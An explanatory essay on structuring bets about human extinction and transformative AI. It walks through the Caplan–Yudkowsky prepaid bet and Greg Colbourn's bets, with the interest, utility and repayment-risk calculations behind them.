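# How to design bets on human extinction and transformative AI that can pay out

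## Why an ordinary bet on the end of the world cannot pay

A bet on human extinction is an agreement between two people whose payments depend on whether humanity still exists at a set date. Interest in such bets has grown with the dispute over transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that greatly changes the economy or human survival. Some researchers think AI may kill everyone within decades or even years, and others find the idea absurd. A bet would put their disagreement on record, but after an extinction nobody is left to collect. Bets on AI that makes everybody rich have a milder problem, because a prize means little to a winner who already has most of what money buys. People have looked for ways around both problems. The side that expects survival can pay in advance, a loan can partly serve as a bet, traders can deal in contracts that run for decades, and bettors can pick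 events that would come before a catastrophe. Bond prices may also already reflect some of the information that bets would provide.

Betting appeals partly because argument has done so little to settle disagreements about these risks. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a tournament in which subject specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists chosen for their forecasting skill) explained their estimates of threats to humanity to one another. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about AI in the long run. Both groups had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither had materially changed the other's views.

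### A plain bet, outcome by outcome

In a bet on catastrophe, the pessimist thinks it likely by a given date and the optimist thinks it unlikely. Suppose each stakes $100 on whether humanity will be extinct by the end of 2040. Odds are the ratio of what a bettor can win to what they risk, so this bet has odds of 1 to 1, also called even money.

| Outcome at the end of 2040 | Pessimist | Optimist |
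|---|---|---|
| Humanity is extinct | Has won $100, which nobody can pay or spend | Owes $100 and never pays it |
| Humanity survives | Pays $100 | Receives $100 |

The pessimist loses $100 if humanity survives and cannot collect any winnings if it goes extinct. A pessimist who puts extinction at 50% therefore expects to lose $50, one who puts it at 90% expects to lose $10, and one who puts it at 99% expects to lose $1. Even a pessimist who is certain of extinction, and so expects to lose nothing, has nothing to gain. Longer odds do not help. If the optimist promised a million dollars against the pessimist's $100, the 90% pessimist would still expect to lose $10, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect the million.

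The optimist's side of the bet is just as uninformative. Someone who privately put extinction at 90% would still gain $10 on average by betting on survival, and could offer any odds without fear of having to pay. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* describes the same pattern as cash flows, with a gain that never happens and a loss that may. The economist Robin Hanson applied the point to markets in Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* and concluded that speculators on the world's end need an asset that keeps its value until as close to the end as possible. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), the economist Bryan Caplan says he thinks the difficulty is easy to remove if the optimist pays first.

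Catastrophes that leave survivors are less clear-cut. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a winner would have to track down debtors after banking and communications had failed, and might find the winnings worthless. A pessimist can also lose by getting the timing slightly wrong. In the essay's example, a pessimist bets on collapse between 2028 and 2030, loses the bet when those years bring a boom, and then loses everything else when the collapse comes in 2032.

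### The value of money in an outcome

Behind the table stands a general rule. A payment counts for a bettor only after multiplication by two numbers: the probability of the outcome in which it arrives, and the value of money in that outcome, meaning how much good one more dollar does its owner there. Write *p* for the pessimist's probability of extinction, *W* for the sum the pessimist would win and *L* for the sum the pessimist would lose. Then

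expected gain = *p* × (value of money after extinction) × *W* − (1 − *p*) × (value of money after survival) × *L*

If money is worth nothing after extinction, the first term is zero for any *p* and *W*, and the remaining term is negative for every *p* below 1. A payout can still have value when only the bettor dies. People buy life insurance, which is in form a bet on their own death, because their families can spend the money, but extinction would kill their families too.

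Philosophers and economists met the general problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, considered the old way of measuring a belief by proposing a bet and finding the lowest odds that the person will accept. If the most someone will risk to win $1 on an event is $2, they believe in it to degree two thirds. Ramsey thought the method fundamentally sound but inexact, since an extra dollar matters less to a richer person and some people simply enjoy or dislike gambling. His replacement compares whole states of the world instead of sums of money. It assumes that for any level of value, there is a possible world at that level in which the event happens and another in which it does not. For most events, a large enough prize or penalty will supply those worlds, but no prize of money can make a world in which everyone is dead a good one.

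Later work treats this as a problem of state-dependent utility, in which the value of money depends on the event being bet on. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses a case that goes back to a letter from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will not bet on the operation's failure at any odds, and an observer who infers beliefs from bets in the standard way must conclude that he gives failure a probability of zero. If he would instead enjoy each dollar half as much after her death, he needs $2 in the event of failure to match $1 in the event of success, and the observer infers that he gives failure a probability of one third, when he actually gives it one half.

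The devastated Mr Smith is in the same position as the pessimist. Baccelli concludes from such cases that the only safe inference from betting behaviour is that a person who cares about payoffs in some event gives that event a probability above zero. On this view, nobody can tell even which of two events a person thinks is more likely from their choices alone. That requires other evidence, such as the person's answer about how much money would matter to them in each event.

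### Bets on abundance

A person who bets that AI will bring extreme abundance is like the gentler Mr Smith. Money would keep some value, so an ordinary bet can work if the odds are long enough. Someone who puts abundance by 2040 at 50%, and thinks a dollar would then do a tenth of the good it does otherwise, needs a prize above $1,000 to risk $100. A doubter who puts abundance at 10%, and agrees about the value of a dollar, can promise up to $9,000 and still expect to benefit, because the money would be worth less to the doubter too. Any prize between those figures suits both. An outsider who saw the believer accept 10 to 1, and ignored the change in the value of money, would infer that the believer puts abundance at about 9%.

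If a dollar would do only a thousandth of the good, the same calculation gives prizes between $100,000 and $900,000, which few private bettors could credibly promise. If it would do no good at all, the bet fails in the same way as a bet on extinction. For this reason iter.ca treats the two futures as economically alike. That is fair for winnings but less so for debts, because extinction leaves no creditors, while after abundance people, records and perhaps courts remain. A person who borrowed in the expectation of abundance may therefore still have to repay, which would be easy for a debtor who shared in the new wealth but could be a real burden for one who did not.

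One partial remedy is to let the stake grow with the economy. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox describes his bet with Hanson about whether the first machine intelligence to overtake humans will derive from emulations of human brains. The loser owes the value, when the bet is settled, of $3,000 invested in funds tracking large American companies when they made the bet. They also agreed to void the bet if its terms no longer make sense, because Fox expects that in an extreme future the bettors and the currency may be gone or changed beyond recognition. If the transition is gradual, the winner could still have some years to enjoy the money.

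### What people want from such bets

The economist Alex Tabarrok defended betting in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He used the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, whose election model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 in favour of Barack Obama. Tabarrok argued that if Silver was honest, he should be willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds, and that such a bet would give him a reason to care about accuracy and no reason to favour a candidate.

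Willingness to bet cannot test whether someone sincerely expects extinction, because nobody can collect or pay after it happens. Suppose a forecaster sincerely puts extinction at 25%, or odds of 3 to 1 against. For an ordinary event with the same odds, risking $100 to win $300 would break even on average, and so would taking the other side. For extinction, the forecaster expects to lose $75 by betting on it and to gain $75 by betting on survival, so even an honest forecaster will refuse the first bet and readily accept the second.

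Many people who call for bets on extinction care more about whether pessimists are sincere than whether they are right. *You can't really bet on doom* retells the psychologist Paul Bloom's meeting with a computer scientist who gave humanity a 99% chance of extinction in about ten years but would not say whether he still saved for retirement. Caplan had already stated the general principle in Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically* (2021), arguing that bets make claims clearer and errors more costly, and that people who refuse to bet at all show that deep down they doubt what they say. This inference may hold for bets on unemployment or elections, but it fails for a plain bet on extinction, because even a fully sincere pessimist should turn that bet down.

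Savings are also weak evidence of whether someone expects doom. Fox notes that most people who fail to save are just careless about the future, while most savers act from habit and prudence. A reader of *You can't really bet on doom* added that someone who expects doom with 95% probability should plan for the other 5%, where a pension would be useful. This follows the same rule about the value of money, but the rule doesn't determine how much a pessimist should spend now, while money still buys things.

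A third hope is that a price, such as the going odds in a market, could show outsiders what informed people believe. Even where everyone can collect, prices mix belief with other motives. The economics blogger Noah Smith, quoted in a LessWrong post that shares his title, *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, observed that people also bet to offset risks they already carry, as homeowners do when they insure against a fire they don't expect. For extinction, *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* identifies the main problem as people's irrationality about such risks and how little a market can do to correct it. Markets correct bad judgement by settling many questions and moving money from those who were wrong to those who were right. But a question about extinction settles in favour of survival every time anyone is there to see it, whether the risk had been one in a thousand or one in three.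 Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), respond to the slow feedback by proposing to score forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's judgements.

A bet can serve one of these aims and fail another. Two public figures who bet $100 publicly stake their reputations, but the sum is too small to make either of them think much harder, and they may choose the odds merely for convenience. A large anonymous market might produce a better price, but it would not test anyone's sincerity.

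### Borrowing, interest and default

Most of the ways around the problem resemble loans, because one side pays now and the other pays back later. A borrower who takes $100 today and repays $200 in ten years pays interest of 7.18% a year, according to iter.ca. The rate is below 10% because each year's interest earns interest in later years, so the debt grows to $107.18 after one year, $114.87 after two and $200 after ten.

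Prices usually rise before the loan is repaid. If inflation is 2% a year, the $200 will buy only what about $164 buys today, and the lender's real interest rate, the return after subtracting inflation, is about 5.1%. The parties can remove the uncertainty about inflation by agreeing to raise the repayment in line with a price index. At 2% inflation, the borrower would repay about $244, and the lender's purchasing power would double.

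The lender also bears counterparty risk, the chance that the other side cannot or will not pay what it owes. If the lender has a one-in-five chance of receiving nothing, a promise of $200 is worth $160 on average. Lenders protect themselves by demanding collateral, property they may seize if the borrower defaults, such as a mortgaged house. Counterparty risk is higher in bets on extinction, because a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment.

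### Tests for a workable design

Four questions help in judging any proposed arrangement.

- Does each side stand to gain in some outcome where money still works? The plain bet fails here, since the pessimist gains in none.
- Will the debt be paid? The answer turns on the debtor's savings, collateral, health and honesty at the settlement date, and on whether courts still function.
- What beliefs do the terms reveal? A person may accept a deal out of a need for cash, a taste for publicity or a wish to offset some other risk, and one signature usually shows only that a belief lies above or below some threshold.
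- What behaviour does the arrangement encourage? It may tempt a pessimist to spend money that a surviving pessimist will need. Bets on lesser disasters raise the older fear that somebody will cause one for profit. Under Fox's post one commenter expected exactly that of any large market in catastrophes, while another replied that people could already bet against oil companies and blow up a pipeline, and that the predicted wave of such attacks had not come. A plain bet on extinction is at least free of this danger, since a saboteur could not collect either.

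## The prepaid bet between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives to a set date. The best-known example dates from January 2017, when Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had warned for years that it might wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The bet has about three years left.

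If AI ends the world by the deadline, Yudkowsky will have had an extra $100 to spend and will owe nothing. Otherwise, Caplan will receive $200, adjusted for inflation, so the repayment multiple (the sum repaid divided by the sum prepaid, after inflation) is 2. Each man can therefore gain while money is still useful to him.

### The settlement clauses

Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the detailed terms, which Yudkowsky wrote. The simplest test is whether any biological humans still live on the surface of the Earth. If they do, Caplan wins, even if their lives are terrible and machines are in charge. This avoids a dispute over whether a lesser catastrophe, or a bloodless takeover by AI, counts as the end of the world. Caplan would lose if the only survivors were in mine shafts. He has since recalled that he offered to bet on complete extinction, but Yudkowsky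 insisted on specifying the surface.

Earth could be empty because humanity had moved to other planets, or because people had copied their minds into computers and were content there. Yudkowsky therefore added a second condition, that an AI outside human control must also be diverting most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to ends of little human value. He uses "cosmic endowment" to mean the resources of the universe that people could one day have used. If the facts are unclear, a third party acceptable to both men will decide mainly on this second condition.

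The bet covers only "nonaligned" AI, roughly AI that does not pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Under another clause, about intent, Caplan wins if somebody deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world and got the ending they wanted. Yudkowsky wins if somebody thought it a great idea to build an AI and turn it loose, and it then killed everyone. Without this clause, the two could argue over whether an AI that did what a murderer wanted was aligned. The distinction matters only for the record, and Caplan said he would happily have bet at the same odds against the end of the world from any cause.

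Yudkowsky also specified that if people still seem to be going about on the Earth's surface, and nobody definitely knows of any advanced AI, he cannot avoid paying by arguing that everyone may be living in a computer simulation or that a hidden AI is deceiving them.

The remaining clauses cover ordinary problems. Caplan's heirs can collect if he dies, and Yudkowsky's principal heir must pay if they inherit more than $200 of value from him. Otherwise Yudkowsky's death would cancel the debt, and the deal would partly be a bet on how long he lives. An old person who didn't care about their heirs could take the pessimist's side on such terms without expecting a catastrophe. If the government retires or distorts the consumer price index, the two men will agree on another index or let a third party decide. The aim is for Caplan to get back twice the purchasing power he paid.

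### Earlier proposals

Ten years earlier, Yudkowsky had described a way to bet on the end of the world in his essay "The Apocalypse Bet" (2007). Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects the same in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value in 2020, the first person pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030.

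With ten payments scheduled in each direction, the person who expects the world to end early is ten ounces of gold ahead if it ends in 2020, level if it ends in 2025, and ten ounces behind if it has not ended by 2030. Each ounce is repaid with two ounces ten years later, so the schedule is equivalent to ten overlapping loans at about 7.2% annual interest in gold.

Yudkowsky hoped that many people would trade such contracts and that the market would show when they expected an apocalypse. He accepted that it would not distinguish between kinds of apocalypse, so a benevolent AI that made gold worthless would count the same as a plague. Hanson objected that the market would merely reproduce interest rates, which depend both on when people want goods and on whether they expect to have to repay. The trades alone cannot separate these two factors.

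Yudkowsky eventually agreed that the scheme would not work, as John_Maxwell notes in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries*. Under the LessWrong post *[link] Betting on bad futures*, a commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky calls Hanson's objection close to a knockdown and regrets not having conceded at once. But Hanson was criticising the market as a source of information. The bet with Caplan needed only payments that would reward each side, and Hanson had not shown that they would fail to do so.

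The LessWrong post was about a newer version of the idea, which George Mason University economist Garett Jones had set out as a guest blogger for Econlib (2012). An ordinary insurance customer pays premiums and receives money if disaster strikes. Under Jones's "uninsurance policy", the person who expects disaster collects the premium at once and pays out only if things turn out fine. He pointed out that insurers already cover happy events, since Lloyd's of London sells policies that pay when a golfer hits a hole in one.

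Jones suggested that a pessimist who receives $1 today should promise to repay $2 in 12 years if the debt is backed by collateral, and perhaps $4 if it isn't. These sums amount to annual interest of about 5.9% and 12.2%, before inflation. If $2 is a fair return on a debt that is sure to be repaid, $4 is fair only if the lender sees an even chance of getting nothing. Jones thought the main obstacle for a pessimist was persuading anyone that they would be repaid.

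### Who should accept

*[link] Betting on bad futures* describes the repayment in Jones's scheme as the original sum, plus interest, plus a penalty for being wrong. Yudkowsky's $200 repayment in the 2017 bet can be divided the same way. If both men regard 2% a year after inflation as fair compensation for waiting, $100 would grow to about $129 over 13 years, so the $200 consists of the original $100, $29 of interest and a $71 penalty. By 2030 Yudkowsky is in effect $129 ahead if the world has ended and $71 behind if it has not. He therefore breaks even if the probability of extinction is 35%, compared with 50% if interest is ignored. People who think extinction is more likely than 35% should want Yudkowsky's side, and people who think it is less likely should want Caplan's.

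The general rule needs a few symbols:

- *k* is the repayment multiple and *T* is the number of years.
- *q* is the optimist's probability of extinction before repayment falls due.
- *s* is the probability that the pessimist repays if the world survives.
- *r* is the real return available elsewhere, which serves here as the price of waiting.

For each dollar handed over, the optimist expects to get back *k* dollars multiplied by the chance of survival and the chance of repayment. The optimist gains if

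(1 − *q*) × *s* × *k* > (1 + *r*)^*T*

The pessimist's condition is the mirror image. Let *p* be the pessimist's probability of extinction and *d* the annual rate at which the pessimist discounts future costs, so that at a *d* of 2% a payment of $102 next year is as burdensome as one of $100 now. A pessimist who intends to repay and has no other way to borrow gains if

(1 − *p*) × *k* < (1 + *d*)^*T*

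An optimist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% expects to get back $1.98 for each dollar and needs only $1.29, so the deal is attractive. It also suits a pessimist who puts the chance at 50%, expects to repay $1.00, and would accept up to $1.29. Someone at 20% expects a repayment of $1.60 and should take Caplan's side. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere should do so, and critics of the 2017 bet argue that a bank loan serves the same purpose.

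The dividing line depends heavily on the interest rate chosen. The figures below are for a stake that doubles over 13 years, with repayment certain and both sides using the same rate.

| Real rate used by both sides | What $100 becomes | Dividing belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about zero |

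The last row follows from the bet's implied annual rate. Money that doubles in 13 years grows by 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5%, a year. At that rate, the whole second $100 is interest and none of it is a penalty.

Doubt about repayment lowers the optimist's limit. With a four-in-five chance of being paid and a 2% rate, the optimist should accept only if *q* is below about 19%. If two people both put *q* between 19% and 35%, neither would lend on these terms, and neither would gain by borrowing and repaying in full. In replies to Caplan (2017), Ted Sanders thought the most likely problem was that the men or their estates would forget about the bet or not bother to settle it, and a reader named Sam suspected that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was tied to how firmly he believed in doom.

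The length of a prepaid bet matters as much as the multiple. LessWrong's *bets registry* lists a 2012 bet in which a user called MixedNuts paid Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky owes MixedNuts $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form, most people have not been uploaded to computers, and disease, old age, work and natural birth persist. The multiple is again 2, but over a century that is a return of only 0.7% a year. Someone who discounts the future at 1% a year would gain by taking Yudkowsky's side even if they were certain to lose the bet.

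### Caplan's bet on interest rates

Caplan said that, in his mind, the bet was mainly that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. At 5.5% he could have turned his $100 into $200 without Yudkowsky's help. He thought such high rates very unlikely, though still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. The condition above gives the same threshold if *q* is close to zero and repayment is nearly certain, because the optimist then gains whenever 2 is greater than (1 + *r*)^13, which means *r* is below 5.5%. The gain depends on the average return over the whole term, so a brief spike in rates would cost him little.

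The point goes deeper than Caplan's confidence in survival. The optimist's condition assumes that the alternative use of the money is worth having even if the world ends, as a good dinner in 2017 would have been. If Caplan would otherwise have left the $100 in bonds, extinction would have made the bonds worthless too. The chance of survival then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving

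*s* × *k* > (1 + *r*)^*T*

An investor who is 90% sure of extinction would still prefer Caplan's side of the bet to a bond that pays 2% after inflation. Both are worth something only if the world survives, in which case the bet pays $200 and the bond $129. Spending the money might be even better for this investor, but that is a decision about how much to save, and the bet is an alternative only to other ways of saving. This is Hanson's 2007 objection from the lender's side.

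### What the bet reveals about each man

Caplan called Yudkowsky's fear fanciful, which is much stronger evidence of what he thought than his acceptance of the bet. At a 2% rate, the deal would also have suited someone who put the chance of extinction at 30% and would otherwise have spent the money, as well as almost anyone who would otherwise have bought bonds.

For Yudkowsky, the same discount rate gives a lower limit of 35% on his probability of extinction by 2030, and no upper limit. If he had put that probability at 90%, he could have promised almost $1,300 for Caplan's $100 and still expected to gain. The lower limit also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 6%, he would have gained even if he had been sure of survival, because he wanted the money early.

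Caplan and Yudkowsky could both have expected to gain from the bet even if they agreed on the chance of extinction. Suppose both put it at 20%, Caplan could earn only 1% a year elsewhere, and Yudkowsky discounted the future at 6%. The expected repayment on each dollar is then $1.60, which is more than the $1.14 Caplan needs and less than the $2.13 Yudkowsky is willing to pay. Scott Sumner, an economist who replied to Caplan, asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan. The best answer he could think of was that two prominent intellectuals had gone on record in a way that people would notice.

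Yudkowsky's explanation weakens the inference further. In a reply to Caplan, he recalled losing two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo in its match with the Go champion Lee Sedol and the other against Donald Trump's election. Caplan had won all of his own bets. Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's luck in winning bets, and his own in losing them, to keep the world in existence, and the terms required Caplan to mention this aim when he announced the bet. Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view about the odds. But he said people could draw some conclusion from the fact that survival until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask of such luck.

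A commenter, Kevin Dick, took the joke almost seriously, arguing that if Yudkowsky saw even a minute chance that Caplan's bets influence events, he was buying very cheap insurance for humanity. The value of survival would then far outweigh the few dollars at stake, and nobody could work out from the terms how likely he thought extinction was. Another commenter, blink, replied in effect that Yudkowsky could hardly believe in such an influence, but agreed that his obvious wish to lose the bet made his beliefs hard to infer.

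Caplan's winning record can be explained by his choosing which bets to make. Sanders thought his real skill was finding people willing to make bad ones. The record has also looked less secure since 2017. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan writes that ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 exam in labour economics. He then bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn As on five of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A that would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class.

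The stakes were so small that almost any motive could have outweighed the money. If Yudkowsky had privately thought extinction impossible, he would have expected to lose about $71 over 13 years at a 2% rate, or some $5 a year. He could have accepted for the publicity alone. A reader at Econlib (2010) had similarly complained that $100 bets show mostly that a person enjoys betting, and wanted people to risk $1,000 and offer generous odds. Larger sums, however, would be harder for a pessimist to repay and would tie up more of the optimist's money.

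Differences in wealth also distort the odds, as Ramsey warned. Suppose a pessimist has $1,000 to spend and values each dollar in inverse proportion to wealth. Losing $200 then hurts about 2.3 times as much as gaining $100 helps, so the break-even probability of extinction, ignoring interest, rises from 50% to 57%. For someone with a million dollars, it stays at almost 50%. The break-even probability is lower for a pessimist who expects to grow richer. If a dollar will matter 30% less to the pessimist in 2030, the 35% threshold in the 2017 bet falls to about 8%.

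Paying in advance also does not balance the bet's effect on reputations. If humanity reaches 2030, people can say that Caplan won, but if AI has killed everyone, nobody will be left to credit Yudkowsky. His reputation can benefit only before then, from the attention the bet draws to his warning. A pessimist who cares about being publicly right may therefore refuse a financially attractive bet, and an observer who ignores this will underestimate how likely that person thinks extinction is.

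A higher repayment multiple can narrow the range of beliefs a bettor might hold. LessWrong also records a bet from 2008 in which a user called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky promised to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligent AI without attending to its safety and the world survived. The multiple is 100, so ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain only if he puts the chance of having to pay below 1%. That chance depends on both how likely such an AI is to be built and how likely the world is to survive it. If he thought there was an even chance that someone would build it, he must have put the chance of survival below 2%, but he could have been quite hopeful about survival if he thought it would almost certainly never be built. A commenter on the 2017 bet who said he had paid the $10 thought the main question was whether such an AI would ever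 exist.

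## Greg Colbourn's bets and the problem of repayment

If Yudkowsky never repays Caplan, Caplan will lose a trivial sum. Repayment matters more in Greg Colbourn's bets. Colbourn is an investor who supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In 2024 he took the pessimist's side of a prepaid bet for €10,000, and he has offered to bet up to $250,000.

### The bet with Vasco Grilo

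The optimist in 2024 was Vasco Grilo, who had until then donated mostly to a fund that mainly supports work on AI safety. He had come to doubt the value of that work and now preferred to help farmed animals. He wanted to bet with someone very worried about AI so that he would have more to give to animals later (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the annual extinction risk over the next ten years at one in ten million.

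Grilo sent the €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US consumer price inflation since April 2024. Grilo will choose in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He leans towards an organisation, because he would lose 10% to tax if he took it himself. If Grilo has died, the money goes to the last organisation he named. When he wrote the post, that was The Humane League, an animal charity.

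Colbourn's debt to Grilo depends on the survival of one family, whereas Yudkowsky's depends on whether anyone still lives on the Earth's surface. Grilo would lose if Colbourn and all his heirs died in an ordinary accident. Grilo also bears some currency risk, because American prices may not track what a euro buys.

Grilo calculated that he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment to arrive for the bet to match his investments. He keeps these in a fund of global stocks, which have returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, that return would turn each euro into 1.05^3.67, or about €1.20. Full repayment would bring back €2 for each euro, and 1.20 / 2 is 60%. He also expected a donation to farmed-animal welfare to do nearly as much good in January 2028 as in 2024, so he saw little disadvantage in waiting beyond the lost investment returns.

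He expected to receive 90%, or €18,000, and counted the €8,000 above his original €10,000 as extra donations. That is correct if he would otherwise have donated the €10,000 to help animals immediately. If he would have left it in the fund until 2028, it would have grown to about €12,000, so the expected gain is €6,000.

Grilo considered extinction so unlikely that almost all of the missing 10% reflects doubt about whether Colbourn will pay. Someone with the same 5% alternative and the same trust in Colbourn would gain by taking Grilo's side of the bet even if they thought there was a 33% chance of extinction by the end of 2027.

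### Two later deals

Colbourn made another arrangement in March 2025. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) reports donating $5,000 to PauseAI's American organisation in return for Colbourn's promise of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. Colbourn owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. Splitting the repayment gives the optimist some money back sooner, and an early warning if the pessimist cannot or will not pay.

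Caplan became the third counterparty. Colbourn had failed to interest him in a bet in 2024, but on 21 April 2026 Caplan announced that they had agreed to one on the same terms as his 2017 bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

The same calculation as for the 2017 bet gives an implied return of 20.8% a year for Grilo and 20.6% for Caplan, whose new bet runs for 3.70 years. The deal with bruce has two repayments, so its implied return is the discount rate that makes their combined value in March 2025 equal $5,000.

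| Deal | Paid at the start | Owed, before the inflation adjustment | Repayment multiple | Implied real annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 2 | 20.8% |
| bruce, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 1.5 | about 21% |
| Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | 2 | 20.6% |

bruce described the implied odds as less favourable than Grilo's. The multiple is indeed lower, but the money comes back sooner, and the annual return is almost the same. All three optimists stand to earn nearly four times the 5.5% a year that Yudkowsky agreed to pay. Caplan called the new bet a much better deal for him than the old one, while adding that people who fear AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

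### Spend the money or lock it up

Critics of prepaid bets argue that returns like these are an illusion, because no sensible pessimist can both enjoy the money and repay it. Suppose a pessimist with €30,000 in savings accepts Grilo's terms, but receives the €10,000 directly, and so has €40,000. A pessimist who expects the world to end by 2028 has good reason to spend it all, but will then be unable to repay the optimist if the world survives, and the optimist should foresee this. Setting aside the €20,000 repayment would leave only €20,000 to spend, €10,000 less than without the bet.

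Yudkowsky seems to have put this objection to Colbourn. A commenter on Grilo's post agreed that Colbourn gains nothing financially if he locks up the money he would have to repay. Another commenter thought Colbourn would do better to give a sum directly to PauseAI than to lock up and lose twice as much to get it the same amount.

A little algebra shows how far the objection reaches. As before, *k* is the repayment multiple. Let *c* be the share of the repayment that the pessimist guarantees by setting aside money they would otherwise have spent before the deadline. For each euro prepaid, the pessimist's spending before the deadline changes by

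1 − *ck*

With a multiple of 2, the pessimist can spend more only if *c* is below one half. But then the money set aside guarantees the optimist less than the euro they handed over. Interest does not help, because it lets the pessimist set aside less, but the optimist could have earned it too. So a prepaid bet can benefit both sides only if some of the repayment comes from something other than money the pessimist would have spent.

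A pessimist with a salary can repay the bet from future earnings, spending the prepayment at once and cutting back to save only as the deadline approaches. One suggestion is to settle the bet on the agreed date but give a losing pessimist another year to find the money, so they could spend everything before the deadline and earn the repayment afterwards. The optimist would have to wait longer and bear the risk that AI had made it hard for people to earn a living, even if it had killed nobody. The arrangement would not suit Colbourn particularly well either, since he has no stable income, which is also why banks won't lend to him.

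Defenders of the 2017 bet also pointed out that money can be useful without being spent. An extra $100 gives Yudkowsky a larger cushion against an emergency, and he can earn the repayment later. This defence is reasonable for $100 but weaker for a large bet. A pessimist who spends the cushion cannot use it to repay the optimist, and if he never spends it, he has paid 20% a year for reassurance.

Colbourn's better reply to critics was that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep about half his money for afterwards. Because he would have kept that money anyway, pledging it does not reduce what he can spend before the deadline, though he will be poorer after it. A pessimist who puts extinction at 99% has much less reason to keep savings, and so has less to pledge. The bet is therefore easier to arrange with a moderate pessimist than with a near-certain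 one, whose sincerity people most want to test.

A similar exchange took place under Jones's post on uninsurance at Econlib (2012). Jones thought people should be able to sell such policies up to the value of everything they own. A reader objected that people could simply sell their possessions and spend the money. Another replied that a homeowner needs somewhere to live before the apocalypse, and can use the house as security without moving out. This makes a house good collateral for such a policy.

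### Will the pessimist want to pay?

A bettor who is able to repay may still choose not to. One commenter on Grilo's post, who was considering similar bets, argued that someone almost certain of doom should spend the repayment money on preventing it and worry about their reputation only if humanity survived. The commenter concluded that anyone who accepted such a bet from them in good faith would be irrational.

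Colbourn answered that he thought the chance that humanity was doomed was perhaps 60%. Even if it were over 90%, he would reject that attitude, because he blames the danger from AI on people who damage what everyone shares for short-term gain. Grilo had considered that Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk. But Grilo expected the world to look about as risky at the end of 2027 as it did in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more alarmed and would pay.

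That reassurance depends on Grilo's own forecast. If AI advances in frightening ways without killing anyone by the deadline, Colbourn will owe €20,000 just when he sees the strongest reasons to spend it on campaigning. A cautious optimist, even one sure of winning the bet, should therefore allow for a higher risk of default if the pessimist's fears come to look more plausible.

### What could guarantee the repayment

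Colbourn would prefer people to rely on his public reputation, which he says he values more than the sums at stake, but he accepts that strangers can't be expected to take his word for it. Relying on reputation has the great advantage of tying up no money. However, reputation should matter least as a safeguard to someone who expects everyone to be dead in a few years. It also doesn't become a stronger safeguard as the bet gets larger, so a person who would pay $500 to avoid embarrassment might still refuse to pay $500,000.

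He has also offered to sell a house he rents out, if necessary, to cover a $250,000 bet. One reader was willing to stake up to $10,000 if an asset such as a building secured the debt. A rental house would be unusually suitable, since it earns Colbourn income in the meantime and nobody would have to evict him from his home to collect. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that the contract would not be enforceable.

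The bettors could also use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the deadline. Full escrow removes the risk that the pessimist will refuse to pay, but it requires the pessimist to lock up the whole repayment. It also replaces trust in the pessimist with trust in the third party, which may have to last for years. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, for example, raises the concern that Long Bets, a site for long-term charity wagers, could collapse or embezzle the stakes.

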